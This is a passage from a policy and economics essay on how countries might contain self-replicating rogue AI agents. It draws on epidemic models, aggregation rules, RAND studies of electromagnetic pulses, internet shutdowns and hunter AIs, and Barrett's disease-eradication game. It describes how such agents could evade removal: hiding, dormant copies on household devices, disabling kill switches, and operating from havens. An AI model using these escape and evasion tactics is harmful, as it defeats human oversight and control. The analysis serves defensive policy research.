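The last premise is that copies from the haven can establish themselves elsewhere, which depends largely on other countries' defences. Suppose agents in a haven create 50 copies abroad each day, and the receiving countries take an average of 4 days to remove each one. If those copies never replicated, about 50 × 4 = 200 would exist abroad at any time.

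Now suppose that each copy abroad produces an average of 0.5 further copies before somebody removes it, so R = 0.5. The 200 copies from the haven lead to another 100, those lead to 50, and so on:

copies abroad = (arrivals per day × days before removal) / (1 − R) = 50 × 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 400

At 400 the population is stable. Each day 50 copies arrive, the existing ones produce another 50, and defenders remove 100. The total rises steeply as R approaches 1, if the removal time stays at 4 days:

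| R abroad | Copies abroad | Removals per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

At R = 1, the population abroad grows by 50 a day without leveling off. If R is above 1, it grows exponentially until the agents run out of vulnerable machines, and would do so even if the haven closed. A country where R stays above 1 because its internet providers are slow to act is in effect a haven too, even if its government doesn't mean to shelter the agents.

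One haven is enough to prevent eradication in this example, however quickly other countries remove their copies, because the haven has copies of its own and keeps sending out more. If the haven removed its copies and sent no more, the expected number abroad would halve about every five and a half days, falling from 400 to below one in about seven weeks.

Control is different because the effects of several havens add up, following something like the sum rule. Five havens like this one would keep 2,000 copies running abroad at R = 0.5. Closing one would reduce the number to 1,600, though eradication would still require closing the other four. A coalition of countries can therefore make progress on control by starting with whichever haven is easiest to deal with, without waiting for the most stubborn one.

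The other countries can also do a lot to limit the number of copies they host. Faster removal shortens the life of each copy and gives it less time to replicate, so cutting the removal time from 4 days to 2 would lower R from 0.5 to 0.25 and the number of copies abroad from 400 to about 133. If removal slowed to 6 days, R would rise to 0.75 and the number of copies to 1,200. Stopping nine out of ten arrivals at the point of entry would also cut the number abroad from 400 to 40, even if R stayed at 0.5.

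A few copies that are hard to find could make the population abroad much larger. Suppose that 5% of copies hide well enough to last 60 days, while the rest still last 4. The average lifetime rises to 6.8 days and R to 0.85, which gives about 2,300 copies abroad instead of 400. Learning to hide might therefore increase the rogue population more than learning to copy a little faster.

Control costs money even when it works. If each removal cost $1,000, the other countries would pay about $37 million a year in the original example, and about $183 million if R were 0.9. Governments could afford either sum. But the damage that copies do before their removal might cost far more, which would weaken the case for settling for control.

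Agents can harm a country without having a copy there. They could steal data or attack a power company from machines inside the haven, so removing the copies from every other country would not stop them. If the haven held 1,710 copies, it would have more than four times as many as all the other countries in the example combined. Those countries would have to rely on their ordinary defences against remote attacks, unless one of them disabled the copies in the haven.

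The answer also depends on whether the harm builds up gradually or comes in a single disaster. If each copy is a nuisance that costs a few hundred dollars a day, 400 copies are tolerable. But if each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the 400 abroad would have about a 14% chance of causing at least one within a year. Nobody has a sound estimate of that probability. The higher it is, the more the weakest-link argument matters, because limiting the number of copies would no longer be enough.

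### The rule depends on the task

Countries would have to do several things to contain a rogue population, and these don't all follow the same aggregation rule. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions sort the parts of AI safety as a whole by the rule each follows. They argue that common safety standards need the combined effort of many countries, partly because developers could otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Basic monitoring follows the weakest-link rule, since unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk. Research breakthroughs follow the best-shot rule. Their example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as intended.

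Blomquist and colleagues also found that international statements on the subject differ on what the public good is. In some, it is safety protocols, while in others it is scientific knowledge or the ability to govern AI. The choice affects the aggregation rule, because one good laboratory can produce knowledge for everyone but can't inspect every data centre.

The paper lists uncontrolled AI systems among the dangers, but the weakest links it identifies are jurisdictions where people develop or deploy AI. Rogue AI agents might operate from a country that does little of either. They would also need continuing shelter, so a government that sheltered them could correct its mistake later, which may not be possible after an unsafe system has caused a disaster.

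Some writers on existential risk also apply the weakest-link rule to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They reason that somebody needs to build an unaligned one, which would pursue goals harmful to humans, only once, so everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer. The best-shot rule would fit better if a safe superintelligence came first and could stop the others. Self-replicating agents of the kind in current tests don't match either case, because people can still remove an agent's copies after its release, and no single success by the defenders would prevent another release.

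For rogue agents, the main tasks divide up roughly as follows:

| Task | Aggregation rule | Effect of one haven |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Minimum among those who hold them | None, unless it holds dangerous weights |
| Detecting copies | Maximum for the tools, weaker-link for the search | Leaves part of the population hard to see |
| Patching machines | Maximum for writing the patch, weaker-link for installing it | Leaves its own machines open to attack |
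| Removing copies from data centres | Minimum for eradication, close to the sum for control | Defeats eradication and makes control dearer |
| Cutting off income | Close to the minimum | Can give agents everywhere a way to earn and pay |

**Securing weights.** A single theft or careless release is enough to make a model's weights impossible to recall. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of a powerful model once malicious actors or the public have its weights. The minimum rule therefore applies, but only to the organisations that hold the weights, most of which are in a few countries. La Nación reports that the US produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5.

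Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could make leading developers seem less responsible for it. The worry is justified for securing model weights, since most governments have no dangerous weights to secure and can contribute little. It is too late to secure the weights of open models that can already replicate.

If one laboratory found a reliable way to recognise copies of a rogue agent, every country could use it. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing internet addresses and using watermarks or other signs that an AI wrote a text. The country with the most to lose might develop such tools even if no other country helped. Blomquist and colleagues call such a state a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. The US is an obvious candidate because it has most of the hardware.

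Developing the tools would not guarantee that others received them. Governments may hesitate to share methods that reveal what their own AI systems can do, and agents might learn to evade methods that become public.

Somebody also has to search each network. A thorough search in one country still helps if its neighbour does nothing, so the weaker-link rule applies to searching. Investigators could observe some of a haven's traffic from outside, but they would have trouble finding copies that seldom communicated. Barnett and colleagues think tracking down rogue agents could be effectively impossible. Copies that worked in small groups, each with its own security habits, would be especially hard to find because finding one group might not lead investigators to the next.

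**Patching machines.** A software company has to write a patch only once, so writing it follows the best-shot rule, but the owners of millions of machines have to install it. Each machine they patch gives the agents one fewer target and lowers R a little, whatever happens elsewhere. Unpatched machines in a haven help its rogue population grow, but they don't make patched machines elsewhere vulnerable again. A country worried about its neighbours can therefore gain a good deal by patching its own machines even if they don't patch theirs, like the resident of Brooks's square island who builds a dyke along the boundary.

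Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly straightforward to remove copies that have stayed in data centres, but they doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. Because five companies own most AI computing capacity, removal from data centres may depend on a few corporate security teams at least as much as on governments. The companies would still have to find copies running in their customers' accounts, perhaps under false names. On hardware the companies don't control, the haven example applies: one country's refusal is enough to prevent eradication, and the cost of control depends on how many copies that country sends abroad.

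**Cutting off income.** A copy that rents its hardware has to receive and spend money. Barnett and colleagues recommend strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and websites that offer paid work. The minimum rule fits quite well here, because an agent rejected by nine companies can still use a tenth that doesn't check identity. The fit isn't perfect, since lenient companies might charge more or handle only small sums, and copies on stolen hardware may need no income at all.

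A country's small size is less of a safeguard with finance than with hardware. A country with 0.01% of the world's AI chips can hold only a limited number of copies, but a small financial centre can serve customers all over the world. If its companies open accounts without checking who the customers are, agents could keep money there and use it to pay for computers in dozens of other countries, even if no copies run in the centre itself.

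## Could one powerful state contain the agents alone?

If one state could remove rogue agents from every country, containment would follow the maximum rule and a haven would matter little. The US is the obvious candidate. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined three measures the US might be able to carry out worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help: electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools designed to fight the agents.

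Vermeer assumed that the AI had spread across the world, or was about to, and that it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government. The agents in current tests are far less dangerous. His doubts about whether the measures would work are still relevant, though a less capable agent might be easier to stop. The damage the measures would cause is harder to justify, because a government that would accept it to prevent a catastrophe would be unlikely to accept it to remove malicious spam bots.

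### Electromagnetic pulse

A state could try to destroy the computers the agents run on, or the power grid that supplies them, by exploding a nuclear warhead high above the Earth. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts.

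Vermeer assumes that the US would have enough suitable weapons for a short list of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. Covering the world would be much harder. A warhead has to explode at a height of less than about 100 kilometres to produce the strongest pulse on the ground, and only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath it then receive more than 75% of that peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous US would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. At that rate, covering all of it would take about 1,500. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

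It is also unclear how many computers the pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. The power grid is probably more vulnerable, but people need it too. An attack would make matters worse if it badly weakened their ability to respond while some agents survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

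Pulses over a single haven would need far fewer warheads. But as Vermeer points out, a government that knows which data centres to target has less destructive options, such as cutting off their electricity. A haven's own authorities can't or won't do this, so a foreign state would have to use sabotage or force. Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects that dealing with AI systems entrenched around the world will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty.

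### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop agents from copying themselves to new machines and coordinating with one another. Vermeer considers three ways to carry one out.

One option is to disrupt routing. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably outside the US, and automated monitoring systems might reverse the change.

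The domain name system, which translates names like example.com into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the US, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers went down, stored records would keep names working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. People would find the internet almost unusable, but a capable agent could use numerical addresses instead.

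The US could also try to cut the internet's physical connections. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private links would still work, and Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help.

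Even a partial shutdown of the internet would do great harm, since financial systems, traffic control and the equipment that runs power and water utilities depend on it. The shutdown would also hamper the people trying to remove the agents, who would have to coordinate without the internet.

None of these methods deletes any copies. In the earlier example, a haven keeps 400 copies running abroad. If a week-long shutdown stopped all copying while defenders kept removing copies at their usual rate, the number abroad would fall to about 70. But the haven would still have its own population, and two weeks after the internet came back, the number abroad would be back up to about 340. Gruetzemacher therefore insists that governments eliminate the threat before they lift emergency restrictions.

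### AI tools that fight the agents

Vermeer discusses two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the agents. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the agents and delete them. If a hunter worked everywhere, containment would follow the maximum rule, because one state could build and release it without anyone's permission.

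The makers of a hunter AI could give it whole data centres to run on, a big advantage over rogue agents, which would have to use whatever computing power they could find on hijacked machines. But the hunter might need as much independence as the agents to beat them, and that would make it hard to control. If it spread by copying itself and its makers lost control of it, they would have created a second rogue population. A built-in off switch would help, but Vermeer warns, in discussing digital vermin, that the rogue agents might find the switch and use it.

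A state that released a program worldwide to hunt the agents would be breaking into computers in other countries. The computers' owners and those countries' governments might not be able to tell the program from the agents, and defences good enough to remove the agents might remove the program too.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, thinks governments should consider such tools for halting the spread. But he expects them to be more useful for eliminating agents that authorities have already cut off from computers and networks, because the tools can't cut agents off as quickly as shutting down infrastructure can. He also warns that agents could hide dormant copies on household devices and restart them when the emergency seemed to be over. To eradicate the agents, the tools would have to find those copies too.

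Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than pulses or a shutdown, but highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments would have to depend on rapid local and national responses planned with partners in advance. A haven may not carry out its part of such a plan. However, Vermeer's conclusion doesn't cover every unilateral action. He left out local measures, and he excluded strikes on power or computing infrastructure because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. A strike on one haven's largest data centre wouldn't have to be global, but it wouldn't remove copies on household devices.

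### Tools that other countries have to adopt

A powerful state can make cheaper best-shot contributions, such as a way to detect the agents, a software patch, or intelligence about where copies are running. People in each country still have to use them.

Suppose R is 1.5 and a new patch closes the only way agents can get into a machine. If owners in one country install the patch on 60% of vulnerable machines, R there falls to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and the agents die out. In another country, where owners install it on only 20%, R is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the agents keep multiplying. Both countries have access to the same patch, and its inventor can't stop the spread in the second country by improving it.

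Internet routing is an example of slow adoption. Engineers have developed a more secure version of the Border Gateway Protocol, called BGPSec. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of members of a routing-security initiative, in which only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version. The survey wasn't representative, but members of such a group are probably more interested than most.

An off switch built into AI chips would face the same difficulty. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single switch can shut off AI today. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation. It suggested that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge ones. Even then, chips already in use would lack it unless someone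 replaced or modified them.

### How officials responded in a simulated crisis

RAND also tested how American decision-makers might respond to rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven who held or had held top positions, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

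The scenario began with a huge cyberattack that hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the advisers learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

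In all four sessions, participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the US would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Participants recognised that they couldn't prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Wrongly blaming China could therefore turn the most useful partner into an enemy.

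They did identify some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised. A government could take these measures at home without waiting for an investigation.

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in every session wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible after the agents had spread so far. In every session, participants also said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing ready before any crisis. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

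The exercise is useful evidence of how American officials and analysts might think, but weaker evidence of whether cooperation would work. The scenario had the agents spread worldwide, which made foreign help look necessary from the start, and nobody played the Chinese government or a haven. It also doesn't independently confirm Vermeer's conclusions, because he co-wrote it with three others.

### The danger of acting too readily

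Under the maximum rule, economists usually worry that every state will wait for another to act. Drastic measures also carry the risk that one state will act when it shouldn't, because a single state can impose them on everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects all the others. Even if every member wants only what is best for the group, the action will happen more often than it should, because only one member has to overestimate its benefits.

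*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner is whoever valued the item most, and so may well have paid too much. Likewise, the state that shuts down the internet would be the one with the most favourable view of a shutdown.

Suppose that five states could each carry out a drastic measure, and that each has a 10% chance of misjudging whether it would do more good than harm. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend on how many states have to agree:

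| States that must agree | Chance that a harmful measure goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial measure is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity prevents almost all rash action, but it gives each state a veto, so it blocks beneficial measures as often as letting each state act freely permits harmful ones. In this example, a majority rule makes both errors much less often. It would do worse if the states relied on the same faulty intelligence, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

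The number of states able to act also matters. Few could set off electromagnetic pulses around the world, so the unilateralist's curse adds little to the danger of that option. Hunter AIs could be a bigger problem, because many governments and companies might eventually be able to build one, and each might be confident it could control its own.

Real governments don't care only about the common good, and this makes rash action more likely. A state might consider a measure that would save it $10 billion but cost it $4 billion and other countries $20 billion. The state would gain $6 billion while the world as a whole lost $14 billion, so it might go ahead even if it had estimated all these amounts correctly.

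The EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, illustrates the problem of acting alone with the example of a single nation using geoengineering to counter climate change. The remedies it lists include deciding as a group, discussing a plan with others before acting, and deferring to the other members. Containment might leave little time for discussion, so governments would have to agree beforehand on who could authorise an emergency measure and on what evidence.

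*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against too much deference. It quotes an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that universal conformity might not have had good effects in the past, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. One of the essay's examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983. But Petrov acted alone to prevent a drastic response, so his example hardly supports a state that wants to launch one. The essay also accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution.

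### Whether to keep a unilateral option

The best reason to keep some unilateral option is that cooperation may fail. A haven can refuse to join a joint plan, and Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control might develop faster than people can make decisions. He also argues that credible countermeasures could deter an AI that was weighing its chances of taking over, although perhaps nothing would deter an agent that simply copies itself whenever it can. Research on a unilateral option could be useful even if nobody uses the option, because better ways of detecting agents and tracing attacks would also help a coalition.

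Relying on that option would be much riskier. Other governments might cut back on their own defences if they expected the US to step in, which is the usual free-riding problem under the maximum rule. Suppose that ordinary national efforts have a 60% chance of containing an outbreak, but confidence in an American hunter AI leads other countries to relax and the chance falls to 40%. A hunter that worked one time in five would raise it only to 40% + (60% × 20%) = 52%, which is lower than if nobody had promised a hunter. The hunter would have to work at least one time in three to make up for the lost effort.

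## Why might the last state refuse when all the others have acted?

No state can count on removing rogue agents from the whole world by itself, so eradication depends on what each government does at home. Suppose that every government but one has removed the copies in its country. *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, shows that the last government may do better by refusing, even though its choice now decides the result for everybody. Barrett's model is about vaccines and infectious diseases, so it needs some adjustment before it can be applied to AI agents.

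### The share that has to be immune

Let R₀ be the reproduction number when nobody has any protection. If a share p of the population is immune, an infected person meets as many people as before, but only the remaining 1 − p can catch the disease:

R = (1 − p) × R₀

To eliminate the disease, a country has to bring R down to 1. The share that achieves this is the critical share:

p_c = 1 − 1/R₀

With R₀ = 5, the critical share is 80%. Barrett gives an R₀ of about 6 for polio and more than twice that for measles, so their critical shares are about 83% and at least 92%.

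Eradication requires elimination in all N countries where the disease circulates, which gives the minimum rule:

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ p_c

If nine of ten equally sized countries immunise 95% of their people and the tenth immunises 70%, the average is 92.5%, but a disease with R₀ = 5 survives in the tenth.

Individuals won't reach the critical share by themselves. Suppose a vaccination costs a person $10, including the risk of side effects, and an infection costs $40. In the model, if no infections arrive from abroad, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection is 5 × (0.80 − p), where p is the share of people who are immune. When 75% are immune, that risk is 25% and the expected loss is $10, equal to the cost of vaccination. Nobody else has a reason to get vaccinated, so coverage stops five points short of the critical 80%. Barrett's first proposition is that some shortfall always remains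 if vaccination costs anything, because the risk disappears as coverage approaches the critical share. Owners deciding whether to patch their computers are in much the same position.

A government can count the benefits to all its citizens and raise vaccination coverage above what individuals would choose. But governments are similarly tempted to rely on one another. Suppose 60% of an unvaccinated person's risk comes from infections at home and 40% from abroad. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, that risk falls by 40% in the last country before its government does anything. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on eliminating infectious diseases, describes the same effect among individuals, with people who refuse vaccination making up a growing share of the unprotected as infections become rare.

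### Two equilibria, and a case with only one

The last state has to choose between controlling the disease indefinitely and paying once to eliminate it. If it eliminates the disease, nobody anywhere needs vaccinating again, so it saves both the yearly cost of control and the yearly losses from the infections that control doesn't prevent. Elimination is worthwhile for the last state if

(yearly saving) / (one-off cost) ≥ discount rate

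The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government marks down the value of future money. At 5%, saving $1 a year forever is worth $20 today.

If the last state passes this test, but no state would reach the critical share while the disease persisted elsewhere, there are two equilibria. In one, every state controls the disease but stays below the critical share, and in the other, every state eliminates it. As in other weakest-link games, the difficulty is then whether states trust each other to do their part.

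Barrett's fifth proposition is that coordination isn't always enough. The test for whether eradication is worthwhile is easier to pass for the world as a whole than for one state, because the global test includes the benefits to everyone. Eradication can therefore be worthwhile for the world while the last state, which considers only its own savings, still prefers control. Reassurance won't change that state's decision, because its refusal doesn't depend on doubts about the others.

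In *Eradication versus control* (2004), Barrett sets out four possible situations:

| Costs and benefits | What states do without outside pressure | What eradication would require |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication costs the world more than it gains | All control | Nothing, since it isn't worthwhile |
| Every state gains from eliminating, whatever the others do | All eliminate | Nothing more |
| Every state gains from eliminating once all the others have | All control or all eliminate | Assurance that the others will act |
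| The last state loses from eliminating, but the world gains | All control | Enforcement |

In the last situation, the other states may not eliminate the disease at all. If they expect the final state to refuse, they know they would have to keep vaccinating against imported cases for ever, which is expensive. In Barrett's model, where all countries are alike, either all eliminate the disease or none does. Real countries differ more, and Barrett notes that many industrialised countries had eliminated measles while it was still killing about 750,000 children a year in developing ones.

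Enforcement is scarce. The World Health Organization (WHO) can issue regulations against the international spread of disease, but it has no power under its constitution to punish states that ignore them. During the polio campaign, it resorted to publicly naming the countries and provinces that fell behind.

Barrett expects the last state to refuse often, but his formulas suggest that it would do so only if it suffers little from the disease and spends little on controlling it. At a 5% discount rate, the state refuses only if its yearly spending on control and its yearly losses from the disease together come to less than 5% of the cost of the final campaign. A state that vaccinates 40% of its people every year and needs to reach 80% once is well above that threshold. A year of control costs it half as much as the campaign, so the campaign pays for itself in two years even without counting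 the infections it prevents.

Real campaigns are less attractive than this, because the last cases are often in hard-to-reach places and eradication also requires worldwide surveillance. The model is also static, Barrett calls his analysis preliminary, and researchers have done little to test it. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, found some theoretical work on encouraging states to take part, but no study that used game theory to estimate a strategy's chances of success.

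### An invented example with AI agents

Suppose that removing all the rogue agents in its territory would cost the last state a one-time $2 billion and save it $50 million a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the yearly savings are worth $50 million / 0.05 = $1 billion today. The state would therefore lose $1 billion by acting, so it refuses.

The agents in that state cost the rest of the world $10 billion a year, which is worth $200 billion at the same rate. The world would recover the $2 billion in about ten weeks. These numbers are all invented, but $10 billion isn't absurd for a bad year. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that the NotPetya worm caused more than that in damage in 2017.

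The last state may refuse because the others have succeeded. Suppose that agents used to cost it $120 million a year, $70 million of which came from copies and attacks originating abroad. Ending the whole loss would have been worth $2.4 billion, enough to justify spending $2 billion. Once the other states had cleaned up, the $70 million loss disappeared at no cost to the last state. Acting would now save it only $50 million a year, which is worth $1 billion at the same rate, too little to justify the $2 billion.

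The result also depends on how far ahead the government looks. At a discount rate of 2%, the saving would be worth $2.5 billion and the state would act. At 10%, it would be worth $500 million. A government that thought only about the next five years would count at most $250 million.

The cost to the last state also depends on timing. Barrett points out that eradicating a disease takes fewer vaccinations when it first emerges than after it has become established. Similarly, removing a few dozen copies of an agent from a handful of data centres might cost the last state far less than $2 billion, so it is more likely to refuse if the other states wait until the agents have spread.

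### How AI agents differ from a disease

For software, p would be the share of machines that agents can't break into. Barrett assumes a vaccine that always works, though he notes that the measles vaccine is only about 80% effective. Patches could be much less reliable against an agent that adapts to each target: in the chain of copies across four countries that Air and colleagues ran, the agent exploited a different kind of flaw at each of its three hops. If patching protects only a share e of the machines that receive it, the critical share becomes

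p_c = (1 − 1/R₀) / e

With R₀ = 5 and e = 0.9, owners would have to patch 89% of machines. With e = 0.8 they would have to patch all of them, and if e were any lower, patching alone could not eliminate the agents. Owners can also be slow to install a patch even when it works. The one that would have stopped WannaCry and NotPetya was available months before either worm struck.

Faster removal would lower the critical share. If defenders halved the time a copy survives, R₀ would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the critical share from 80% to 60%. Removal times differ between countries, so the critical share would too, although Barrett assumes the same R₀ everywhere. A country with R₀ = 2 could eliminate the agents by protecting 60% of its machines, while one with R₀ = 5 would fail at 75%. The weakest link is the country that falls furthest short of its own critical share, which may not be the one that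 protects the smallest share of its machines.

The minimum rule also depends on infections spreading mostly within countries. Barrett notes that if the whole world mixed evenly, only the global average would matter. People don't mix that way, but software can reach a machine on another continent as easily as one nearby. In the earlier example, nine countries have 95% protection and the tenth has 70%. If agents chose targets at random from all ten and every country removed copies at the same speed, R would be 5 × (1 − 0.925) = 0.375, and the agents would die out everywhere, including in the tenth country. A haven prevents this by leaving its copies running, and an adaptive agent could learn to concentrate on the country where break-ins succeed.

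R may also change with the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that work together to break into computers, so that a larger group succeeds more often. A small population then dies out, while a large one of the same agents grows. In one illustration, a population of 16 agents shrinks, and growth begins only above about 463. If other governments' efforts brought the population below such a threshold, the remaining agents could die out even if the last state refused to act.

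That hope is weak for a haven, because the threshold depends heavily on how fast agents are lost. By Crawley and Tanaka's formula, doubling the loss rate would raise the threshold from 463 to about 1.7 million, but halving it would lower the threshold to 16. A state that removes no agents would probably have a low loss rate, and so a low threshold. Crawley and Tanaka present this as theory, and nobody has measured whether current agents have such a threshold or where it would be.

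The biggest difference from a disease like smallpox is that, after the last copy has gone, a cleaned computer is as vulnerable as before unless its owner also fixes the flaw, whereas vaccinated people stay immune for a long time. Two recent models of a related problem, in which AI agents pass harmful instructions or behaviour to one another without copying any weights, leave out lasting immunity for this reason. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a reset session can become infected again. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that even if operators cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle of interaction, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model they ran on. The percentages mean little because the projection assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, but it illustrates how cleaning without immunity can go on indefinitely.

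For the last state, this makes part of a one-off cost permanent. If it had to spend $30 million a year keeping agents out after removing them, the annual saving in the example would fall from $50 million to $20 million, and that smaller saving would be worth only $400 million. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) found that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either eradication or a low vaccination rate, never a high one, because a state that already vaccinates close to the critical share should vaccinate slightly more, eradicate the disease and stop paying. That reasoning fails for agents because the state must keep paying after it removes them. Strict control could therefore well be the best policy, and a state that chose it over elimination wouldn't necessarily be acting foolishly or selfishly.

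Stored weights make matters worse. Barrett lists the absence of a non-human reservoir among the conditions for eradication, because a disease that survives in animals can return to people. Public copies of a model's weights are a reservoir of this kind, and so are private copies on a criminal's disk. If each new release undid the eradication completely, its value would be

(yearly saving) / (discount rate + expected releases per year)

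In the invented example, without the extra $30 million for upkeep, this gives:

| Average time until a new release | Worth to the last state | Worth to the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| 20 years | $500 million | $100 billion |
| 5 years | $200 million | $40 billion |
| 1 year | $48 million | $9.5 billion |

Even if agents were released again every year, the other states would gain far more than the $2 billion that removal costs, but the last state would have almost no reason left to act. The risk of re-release therefore strengthens Barrett's point about the last state more than it weakens the case for removing the agents, at least while they do as much damage elsewhere as in the example.

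### Four kinds of state that might not cooperate

The state in the example is indifferent. It would gain a little from removing the agents, but not enough to make it act. Other states might fail to act for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one could be useless for another.

| Kind of state | Why the agents stay | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | It wants them gone but lacks the skills, equipment or authority | Help with the work |
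| Indifferent | Removal costs more than it gains | Cheaper tools, or payment |
| Profiting | It or its companies earn money from them | Exclusion, or payment with checks |
| Hostile | It values the harm they do to others | Exclusion, deterrence and better defences elsewhere |

The last state may be unable to act rather than unwilling. Even if containment would save it far more than it cost, it would still have a rogue population if nobody in the country could find the copies or had the power to order a company to delete them. Smallpox eradication depended on outside help because some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, according to Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, accepts that weakest-link goods give rich countries a reason to help failed states, but thinks the book ignores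 that each rich country would also like the others to pay for that help.

A state can be indifferent because it has more urgent problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where famine was a much bigger problem than a mild form of smallpox. A poor country with few computers might take a similar view of rogue agents that mostly attack foreign banks. Other states could make action cheaper, instead of more rewarding, by supplying detection tools and trained staff. If this cut the cost of removal from $2 billion to $900 million, acting would be in the own interest of the state in the example. Barrett similarly suggests that lowering vaccine prices may work better than promoting disease control directly. If the cost couldn't fall far enough, a payment might cover the difference.

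A state that profits from the agents would lose money each year by removing them. Suppose that the agents pay local companies $120 million a year for computers and electricity, and do $50 million of damage in the country. Removing them would cost the state $2 billion plus $70 million a year, for a total present value of $3.4 billion. Free tools would leave most of that loss in place if the state still had to find workers to use them. Even if removal became free, the state would lose $1.4 billion. Exclusion would change the calculation if it cost the state more than $170 million a year and ended as soon as the agents were gone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set a precedent by restricting trade with states that refused to comply, as Anomaly recounts. Other states could also pay the state to remove the agents, but they would have to monitor it, since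 it could take the money and let the agents return.

Barrett's model doesn't cover hostile states, because it assumes that every country is better off without the disease. A hostile government would count other countries' losses as a gain. If it valued them at one cent in the dollar, the $10 billion of damage abroad would be worth $100 million a year to it, twice what the agents cost it at home. Training its officials would be pointless, and a payment would have to outweigh its strategic aims. Threats may work better if the government cares about its trade or fears retaliation, and it also has some reason to worry that agents nobody controls will spread through its own networks. If it still refuses, other countries will have to rely on control.

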